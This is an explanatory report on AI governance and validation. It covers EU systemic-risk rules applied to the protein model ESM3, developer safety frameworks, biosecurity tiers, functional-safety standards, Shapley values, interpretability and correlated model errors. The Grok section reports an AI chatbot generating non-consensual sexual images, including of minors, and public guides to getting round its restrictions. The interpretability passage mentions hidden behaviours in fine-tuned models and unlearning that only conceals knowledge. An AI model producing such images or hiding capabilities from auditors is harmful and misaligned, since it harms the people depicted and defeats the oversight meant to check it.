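The paper also discusses EU law, which requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons, typically by limiting access. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their availability, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But the legal definition of systemic risk covers only general-purpose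 models, so these duties don't apply to a narrow model, however dangerous it is.

### Where ESM3 falls on the EU's tests

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this definition is hard to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test based on a model's outputs and its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

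ESM3 comes in three sizes. Anyone can download the smallest, while the developer offers the others only through an online service with safety filters. The table covers the smallest and the largest.

| Test | Requirement | Open ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | Largest ESM3, 98 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, from the Act's preamble | At least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data | Meets it | Meets it |
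| Compute for a general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP | Probably below | Above |
| Outputs of a general-purpose model | Language, or images or video made from text | Doesn't meet it | Doesn't meet it |
| Legal definition | Significant generality and a wide range of distinct tasks | Disputed | Disputed |
| Compute at which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Below | Below |

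The second row differs from the paper. Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the Commission's lower threshold. But they also report that it has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens (small units of data). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training would take 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion, or about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a fifteenth of the threshold. The same rule gives 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest ESM3, so the paper's figure fits that model far better.

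This weakens the most important part of the paper's case. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version because a malicious user could run it privately, but that version probably meets neither part of the Commission's rough test. The largest version meets the compute part, but the developer already controls access to it.

The Commission may designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The annex gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output, which Qureshi and colleagues take as a sign that lawmakers were thinking of biological risks. They recommend that the Commission designate ESM3.

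### Whether a protein model is general

The disagreement is mostly about the word "generality". The Commission chose language as a criterion because models trained to generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 is general within biology. It can generate sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that fits a given structure, label a protein's functions and refine a design, all with little retraining.

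The Commission's examples count against this reading. A model trained only to forecast weather or simulate physical systems is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, even if its training used 10²⁴ FLOP. The same applies to models that only play chess, transcribe speech or write songs. A weather model can predict rain, wind and temperature without being general in any ordinary sense, and ESM3's tasks all concern proteins. The annex's mention of biological sequences is inconclusive, since it could refer to a chatbot that also reads DNA.

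However, the guidelines are more flexible than the paper suggests. A model that fails the rough test still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss this exception, which would let the Commission include ESM3 without rewriting the guidelines. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

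The paper is therefore more convincing about what the law should be than about what it is. The range of things a model can do is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. An image generator can qualify as general-purpose because people ask for many kinds of picture, while a model that only made viruses more contagious would not qualify. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", but in practice the first test is compute and type of output. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. The upper threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

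Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 under a broad reading of the Act, or revise its guidelines to recognise generality within one field. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose to have systemic risk, or use other laws, such as export controls. Qureshi and colleagues prefer designation together with new guidelines, because these are quick. An amendment would take longer but would deal with the actual problem. None of the four would do much about the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded, so they would mainly help with later models.

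### How developers use capability thresholds

The largest AI developers apply the fourth view more directly. Each publishes a safety framework describing how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards.

In outline, the developer picks a few areas of severe risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and imagines how a model could contribute to a catastrophe in each. It sets a threshold by describing the help a model would have to give to make that contribution. It then tests each new model, often starting with quick checks and doing a deeper assessment if the results are worrying. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards set for that level or holds back the release.

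Marshall and colleagues describe how three developers have applied their thresholds. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 strong safeguards because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the higher CB-2 threshold, which concerns help for experts and new kinds of weapon. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for weapons of mass destruction, but the model reached an earlier alert threshold, and the company added safeguards as a precaution.

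In these cases, the threshold depends on how much the model would help a person, and a chatbot can reach it without taking any action. Agency still matters in testing. Google, for example, gives a model extra software so that the results also reflect what people could build with it.

### The Oxford comparison with risk-management standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., October 2025), by researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, compared five of these frameworks with international standards. The frameworks were those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The standards were ISO 31000, its AI version ISO/IEC 23894, and two safety standards, one of them for medical devices.

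Their main criticism is that developers seldom explain their thresholds. Under the standards, an organisation should justify the level of risk it accepts by the likelihood and severity of harm. The developers mostly describe a scenario to avoid, without stating how it relates to likelihood and severity. They also leave unclear whether thresholds with similar labels in different areas represent similar levels of risk. Anthropic was among the most explicit, explaining that it loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories.

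Aviation offers an example of a justified threshold. Regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying, and an engineer can compare a design with this figure. A developer whose model crosses a threshold for helping novices knows that the risk has risen, but doesn't know how many people will attempt an attack, or whether the chance of a successful one has gone from 0.8% to 1.6% or from one in a million to two in a million.

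Even so, a numerical limit isn't the obvious answer. Aviation has records of a great many flights, but there have been very few biological attacks, so a precise figure for AI would be mostly guesswork. The developers could still explain why they set a threshold where they did and how uncertain they are, which is all the standards require.

Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers tend to work from a fixed list of risks, while the standards require a search for new ones. OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existed before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions keep attention on catastrophes, but they exclude serious risks that nobody can yet measure, which the Berkeley profile tells developers to track.

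The frameworks do include several useful measures that general standards rarely mention, such as early warning signs that trigger further tests, attempts by outsiders to defeat the safeguards, and releasing a model in stages. The standards are also slow to change and were written mainly for systems with a single application. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two, with developers tying their thresholds explicitly to likelihood and severity.

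### The sexualised images made with Grok

A model can also enable people to do harm that falls far short of a catastrophe. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress real people in photographs. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes sexualised images of women, celebrities and politicians, and reportedly of minors, made from ordinary photos posted online. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 at least, based on research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

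Grok needed no agency for this, only a photograph and a typed request.

Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing such images on 7 January 2026. Later that month xAI announced technical restrictions, but according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), they did not solve the problem. In June a *Wired* investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly.

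The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Lawmakers also changed the AI Act. The Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025 had not mentioned such images, but the Council of the EU and the European Parliament each added a ban in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It took effect on 2 December 2026. (The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties to the latest dates the Commission had proposed, in December 2027 and August 2028.)

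The ban covers AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the ban also covers systems intended for other purposes, such as generating holiday photos, if such sexual images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken adequate safety measures.

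Whether the user or the maker is responsible for a model's harmful output is still in dispute. In July xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was itself being sued on the grounds that the maker is responsible. Both can be at fault. A user who asks for such an image is plainly to blame, but only the company can stop other users from doing the same.

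The Grok case supports the fourth view's claim that a model without agency can do serious damage, but it fits less well with the idea that capability should determine the safeguards. Other programs could already make fake nudes. Grok's images spread so widely at least partly because the tool was inside a social network, where users could both make and publish them. A framework limited to new and catastrophic capabilities would probably not have covered the problem.

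The new ban is a better guide to regulating by capability than the compute thresholds, because it depends on what a system can be made to produce and how well the provider prevents it. The same approach would be difficult to apply to biology. A tester can see immediately that an image generator has undressed someone, but usually can't tell whether a new protein is harmful without making it, which may itself be dangerous.

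### A biosecurity taxonomy that also counts autonomy

Chan and colleagues assign biological AI to risk tiers based on a combination of how useful an ability is for misuse, how easily people can get it, and how bad the consequences could be. They reject ranking by ability alone. The table shows some of their ratings.

| Ability | Tier | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altering proteins while keeping their function | High | Could defeat safety checks on DNA orders |
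| Running laboratory experiments automatically | High | Consequences grow with autonomy and access to tools |
| Predicting biological risks | Moderate to high | Someone could turn a defensive tool to harmful ends |
| Designing proteins or predicting their structure | Moderate | Depends on the context |
| Analysing data | Low | The risk is indirect |

Protein design, ESM3's main use, is only moderate-risk by itself. The risk tier rises if the user can also have DNA made, is an insider at a laboratory, or lets a system carry out the work on its own. Two laboratories could therefore use the same model at different levels of risk.

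Autonomy is included because an agent connected to laboratory robots could supply some of the hands-on skill that lab work still requires. In trials so far, AI has helped people more with biological tasks on a computer than with work in the lab. But in one set of experiments, a language model wrote instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA. If such systems become common, a design that is harmless now because the person who has it can't make it may become dangerous, even if the design model doesn't improve.

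This is a good objection to using capability as the only criterion, but it doesn't show that agency matters more. Altering proteins gets the same High rating as automated experiments, even though a model can do it without taking any action. Chan and colleagues also call the ratings a heuristic rather than a validated scoring system, and say that no real laboratory incident has yet demonstrated the feared failures of autonomous agents.

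A developer would find the taxonomy hard to apply to an open model, because it can't know whether a user has a robot or wants to cause harm. The developer therefore has to set safeguards for the most dangerous setting it can reasonably foresee. A laboratory that uses the model knows its own setting and should reassess the risk when that changes, for instance before it starts sending designs straight to a machine that makes DNA.

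## Whether a model too complex to explain can be validated

All four views depend on someone checking that a model does its job. Bank reviewers have traditionally begun by asking why the model should work. For a three-variable formula that estimates mortgage losses, the answer fits on a page. Borrowers with less income, more debt or a smaller deposit are more likely to cost the bank money, and a reviewer can question the weight the formula gives each factor. A large language model has billions of weights. Its developer can describe the training data and method, but nobody can fully explain why the model gives one answer rather than another.

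Some argue that nobody can properly validate a model too complex to explain, because good test results may have a bad cause. Suppose a fraud model flags payments made at 3 a.m. because every fraud in its training data came from one gang that worked at night. It will score well only as long as that gang commits the fraud. Others answer that a bank needs its model to be right, not understandable, and can measure whether it is right. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve took a position between the two, accepting that evaluating a model's theory may be impractical for some models but counting complexity as something that increases a model's inherent risk.

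### What functional-safety standards assume

Engineers face a stricter version of the same problem. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning equipment, and its main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. As *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains, engineers analyse the hazards, derive safety goals from them, and assign integrity levels that dictate how rigorous the analysis, design and verification must be. The hazards of automatic emergency braking, for example, include failing to stop for a pedestrian and braking hard on an empty motorway. Engineers turn each safety goal into written requirements and split these into smaller ones, until every piece of code has a requirement that explains why it exists and every requirement has a test.

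This works well for ordinary code. If the specification requires the car to brake when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead, a reviewer can find the line that does this, read it, and test it at 19, 20 and 21 metres.

The component that recognises pedestrians in a camera image has no agency, since it only returns a category and other software applies the brakes. But nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so developers train a network on examples. The requirement "detect pedestrians" doesn't settle whether to count a child in a dinosaur costume or a life-size photograph of a man on the side of a bus. The network's output in these cases depends on its training images, and probably nobody decided what it should be.

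Even a perfect specification would leave a second gap, because no line of code can be compared with it. The program multiplies numbers, and its behaviour comes from millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Testers of ordinary software also make sure that their tests run every branch of the program, because an untested branch may hide a fault. This check is useless for a typical image network, because every picture goes through the same multiplications and a single photograph is enough for full coverage.

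According to *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024), many safety standards predate the wide use of machine learning, and testing gives less assurance than it does for normal software because machine learning is non-deterministic. Non-determinism can't be the whole explanation, since a network with fixed weights can return the same answer to the same image every time. The larger problem is that testers have no good reason to expect the same answer to an image that differs only by a shadow.

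### How the standards have responded

One response was to widen the definition of a safety problem. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from "correct but inadequate function", in the words of *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A detector that misses someone in dark clothes against a dark wall is working as its developers trained it to, so engineers who looked only for malfunctions would not list the hazard.

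ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes it as calling for processes to manage the risks of learned components, including their unpredictable behaviour on inputs unlike their training data. The standard has clauses on operational monitoring, risk control and human oversight. A car maker might respond by adding a monitor that detects unfamiliar camera images, in heavy snow for instance, and slows the car. This is sensible, but the car maker then has to validate the monitor, which may itself be a learned component.

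Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), numbered TR 5469, describes risk factors and available methods for three situations, which differ a great deal in difficulty:

- A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls, such as a mechanical stop on a robot arm. Engineers can validate the stop without understanding the AI. The $100 limit on refunds in the earlier example of the bank works in the same way.
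- Engineers use AI to design or write a safety function. If a language model writes the braking code, the result is still ordinary code that a reviewer can read and trace to a requirement.
- The AI is inside the safety function, like the pedestrian detector. Here the specification problem remains.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives engineers information but doesn't set requirements. Its successor is the TS 22440 series. BSI, the British standards body, lists the scope as unchanged, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is meant to contain requirements. The comment period on a draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

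Instead of tracing code to requirements, engineers can write an assurance case, a structured argument that a component is safe enough in a stated setting, with evidence for each claim. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a method for building such arguments throughout the development of a learned component. Under AMLAS, these arguments are meaningful only in the context of the wider system and its operation. In at least one realistic example, cited in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), the SMIRK project used this approach to produce a complete safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system. But a general chatbot, unlike a pedestrian detector, lacks a single task and a setting that engineers can describe.

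### Shapley values

SR 26-2 mentions two substitutes for evaluating theory: interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models. One widely used interpretability measure is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 as a fair way for players in a game to share a joint payoff. In a credit model, the players are the features, such as income, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output.

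The share of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n features, and S is any group of them that leaves out *i*. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The last bracket is the change in expected output when feature *i* is added to S. The fraction in front gives equal weight to every order of adding the features.

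A credit scorer that uses only income and missed payments might predict a 5% chance of default on average. For one applicant, it might predict 8% from income alone, 11% from missed payments alone, and 20% from both.

- Income adds 8 − 5 = 3 points if it comes first and 20 − 11 = 9 points if it comes second. The average is 6.
- Missed payments add 11 − 5 = 6 points if they come first and 20 − 8 = 12 points if they come second. The average is 9.

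The two shares add up to 15 points, the gap between this applicant's 20% and the average of 5%. US lenders have to give people the specific reasons for refusing them credit, and a list of shares like this is a convenient starting point. Reviewers can also use it to look for bad reasons. In the fraud model, the time of day would get a large share, and a reviewer who knew about the gang might object. But the calculation only shows what moved the output, so the reviewer has to decide whether it should have.

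With 30 features there are about a billion groups to consider, so software usually estimates the shares. For a language model that reads a 2,000-word file, a share for each word would be very hard to calculate and probably harder to interpret.

### Why explanations of the same output can disagree

A simpler method gives different figures for the same applicant. Removing income lowers the full prediction from 20% to 11%, a drop of 9 points, and removing missed payments lowers it to 8%, a drop of 12. The drops add up to 21 points because the two features reinforce each other and the method counts that effect twice. Neither method is wrong, but they measure different things, so a bank that wants one number for "the importance of income" has to decide which of them it wants to measure.

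Even two Shapley calculations can disagree, because computing v(S) requires deciding what it means not to know a feature. Suppose a model uses only missed payments, and predicts a 20% chance of default for people who have them and 4% for everyone else. A quarter of all applicants have missed payments, so the average prediction is 8%. The bank also records each applicant's postcode, which the model ignores. In one poor district, half of the applicants have missed payments. Consider an applicant from that district who has missed payments.

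| How the analyst fills in missed payments when only the postcode is known | Prediction from postcode alone | Share of postcode | Share of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all applicants | 8% | 0 points | 12 points |
| From applicants in the same district | 12% | 2 points | 10 points |

If a regulator asks whether postcode affects the score, the answer from the first calculation is no, which is correct as a description of the model's arithmetic. The answer from the second is yes, in the sense that people from the district tend to get worse scores. A bank could truthfully report whichever answer it prefers. To prevent this, the bank should choose its method before it sees the results, and reviewers should ask for results from at least one other method.

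Researchers who look inside language models run into the same difficulty. They often study neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into a single number and pass it on. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" to the output. It does so when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates, the kind much earlier research relied on, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what the neuron contributes to the output.

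### What researchers can read inside a network

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons mostly start by detecting one thing and then come to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". For years, most of the field had believed that neurons were nearly impossible to read because each one mixed unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence.

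Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied. Better tools and newer models account for some of the increase, but Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

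The essay got a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, mentions that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they seem to, because someone can know what most of the parts respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

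Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model could use a description to tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that restoring the real activations would have repaired. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the model they studied raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%.

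This suggests that a reviewer could ignore most of the network at any given moment. But the remainder is large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Bigger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. If 3% of those 286,000 could not be explained, as in Cammarata's estimate for a different model, about 8,600 neurons would remain unexplained for every token.

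Other findings support the view that neurons are easier to interpret than people thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that researchers can trace a model's computations through about as few neurons as features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate the model's concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

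Reviewers can already use some interpretability methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead. A reviewer who only asked the model questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone. However, neurons usually did worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

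None of this validates a particular use of a model. A bank that drafts letters with a language model wants to know how often the model will state the wrong appeal deadline, and under what conditions. Reviewers might find neurons for deadlines, dates and appeals, which would show that the model represents the right concepts. They still could not use those neurons to calculate an error rate or rule out a failure on letters about joint accounts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that early researchers hoped to anticipate problems nobody had yet seen. That is much harder than describing how neurons behave on known text.

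Two of the leading research teams have lowered their ambitions, at least for now. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving particular problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on detecting and investigating misbehaviour. One reason was that the reasoning a model writes out before answering may become a less reliable guide to its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Reviewers should therefore be cautious about relying on that written reasoning as the explanation.

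### Whether a second model is an independent check

The other substitute in SR 26-2, benchmarking against another model, does not require examining the model's internal workings. If two models agree, their answer seems more likely to be right, but less so if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a bank uses two models that each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. But if the second model is wrong half the time when the first one is, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of cases. Each model's error rate is 10% either way, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

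Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both error rates are 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so the 5% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

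Buying the second model from a different company may help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. In the bank's example, that difference would reduce the joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Even this small benefit was unreliable in the experiment. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, while pairs from the same family accepted 9.8% with one type of classifier and 8.4% with another. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

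In the 2025 study cited earlier, Kim and colleagues also examined 349 models on a second leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Models with the same developer or underlying architecture overlapped more. But one pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a buyer could not have learned of the overlap from the companies' names.

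Benchmarking can also make a good model look worse than it is. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were mistaken. A bank that compares a new model with its old one should have people examine a sample of the cases where the outputs differ before it blames the new model.

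Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, that makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items were ambiguous, so "wrong" sometimes means only that the models disagreed with most people. Even so, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, hardly better than its best member's 71.8%.

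A bank that measures the correlation pair by pair can still underestimate how often all its models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%, and a faulty answer key would also make every model appear to fail. But if the result holds, no system that picks one of the models' answers can get more than about 95% of such problems right.

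A bank can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Two models that each accept both claims must share an error. A bank could ask its models whether a customer's deadline falls before 1 March and, separately, whether it falls on or after that date. But a model that consistently uses the wrong date would answer yes to one question and no to the other, just as a correct model would. Models that rarely contradict themselves would therefore pass this check even if they shared many errors.

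Under the stricter rule in ISO 26262, car engineers can meet a demanding safety requirement with two less rigorously developed components only if they show that the components are independent. On the evidence so far, two language models would rarely qualify. The bank can check appeal deadlines much better with a short conventional program that compares the date in the letter with the date in the customer's record. The program may have faults, but they are unlikely to be the same as the language model's, and a reviewer can read every line of its code.

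### Approving a model on its results

Drug companies have to show in controlled trials that a medicine is effective and acceptably safe, but they don't have to explain why it works. US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still don't agree on how it works. It seems odd to require an explanation for a program that drafts letters when regulators don't require one for a drug that people take every day for decades.

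The comparison with drug trials is fair, but meeting the same standard would require a lot of the bank. A drug trial tests a fixed product for a stated condition, compares it with an alternative, and measures an outcome chosen in advance. Doctors and companies keep reporting side effects after approval because a trial can miss rare ones.

A bank could do the same for its letters. Suppose it refuses 4,000 mortgage applications in a few months. It picks 2,000 of these applicants at random to receive letters that the model drafted, and employees write to the rest. Two weeks later, it asks every applicant why the bank refused the mortgage and how long they have to appeal, and compares the answers with its own records. If 300 people who got an employee's letter are mistaken, and 240 who got the model's, the difference is 60, or about 2.8 standard errors. That is good evidence that the model's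 letters are clearer, and nobody had to explain a single neuron to get it. (If many people don't reply, the evidence is weaker.)

The trial's result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Every lithium carbonate tablet contains the same compound, but a vendor may change a language model every few months, and the bank can't assume that the new version will do as well. The bank should keep using the tested version for as long as the vendor allows, and repeat at least part of the trial when the version changes.

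The trial's result also applies only to letters like those in the trial. Doctors can extend the results of a drug trial to new patients with some confidence because human bodies work in broadly similar ways. The bank has no comparable reason to expect the model to perform the same on letters refusing business loans, so it would need another trial before using the model for them. A reviewer could see at once that the three-variable mortgage formula doesn't apply to business loans, because it doesn't include a company's revenue.

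## What a test score shows about a model's risk

Nobody can work out a language model's error rate by inspecting its neurons, so the decision to use a model depends mainly on tests. Suppose clinicians grade 3,000 answers from a new version of the health chatbot and find no serious errors. That is a good result, but the chatbot could still make many serious errors once it answers a million questions a day.

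### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that an answer is seriously wrong. If the tests are independent, the probability of n sound answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3, and therefore:

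p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, the model would pass all n tests at most one time in 20.

After 3,000 tests without a serious error, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors is 0.1%, so a chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still make anywhere from zero to 1,000 serious errors a day.

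| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Serious errors a day in 1,000,000 answers | Grading time at two minutes an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 100,000 hours |

The company's limit was five harmful events a day. If people act on 5% of serious errors, the company can tolerate 100 such errors a day, and it needs 30,000 tests with no serious errors to be confident that the model stays within that number. If the clinicians find even one serious error in the 30,000 tests, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. That is 158 errors a day, which is more than the company can tolerate.

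The same 3,000 tests would be much more reassuring to a bank that sends 5,000 letters a year, because a failure rate of 0.1% would mean only five bad letters. How reassuring a clean test is therefore depends on how often people will use the model, which is not a property of the model itself.

### Where test questions come from

The rule of three applies only to the kind of questions in the test. If the company picks 3,000 questions at random from last month's conversations, the limit holds for that month's conversations. Before a model's first release, there are no conversations to pick from, so testers write their own questions or take them from exams and older tests.

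Test questions tend to be complete and correctly spelt. A tester might ask how much paracetamol a four-year-old weighing 16 kg can have. A parent might type "temp 39 gave her the pink stuff is more ok", leaving out the child's age, the name of the medicine and the time of the last dose. Three thousand good answers to questions like the tester's are very little evidence of how well the model would answer questions like the parent's.

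Random sampling is uncommon even in published tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the subject, examined 445 benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% took their tasks entirely from readily available data. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review illustrates the problem with a mathematics exam that pupils take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it does with larger ones.

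Selection bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because red teams keep the questions that produce dangerous answers. If 30 of their 100 questions do so, the company has 30 faults to fix, but the result doesn't show that 30% of the model's answers to ordinary questions are dangerous.

### Construct validity

A test that measures the wrong thing is of little use, even with a perfectly random sample. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and "safety" and "reasoning" in a language model are hard to measure for the same reason.

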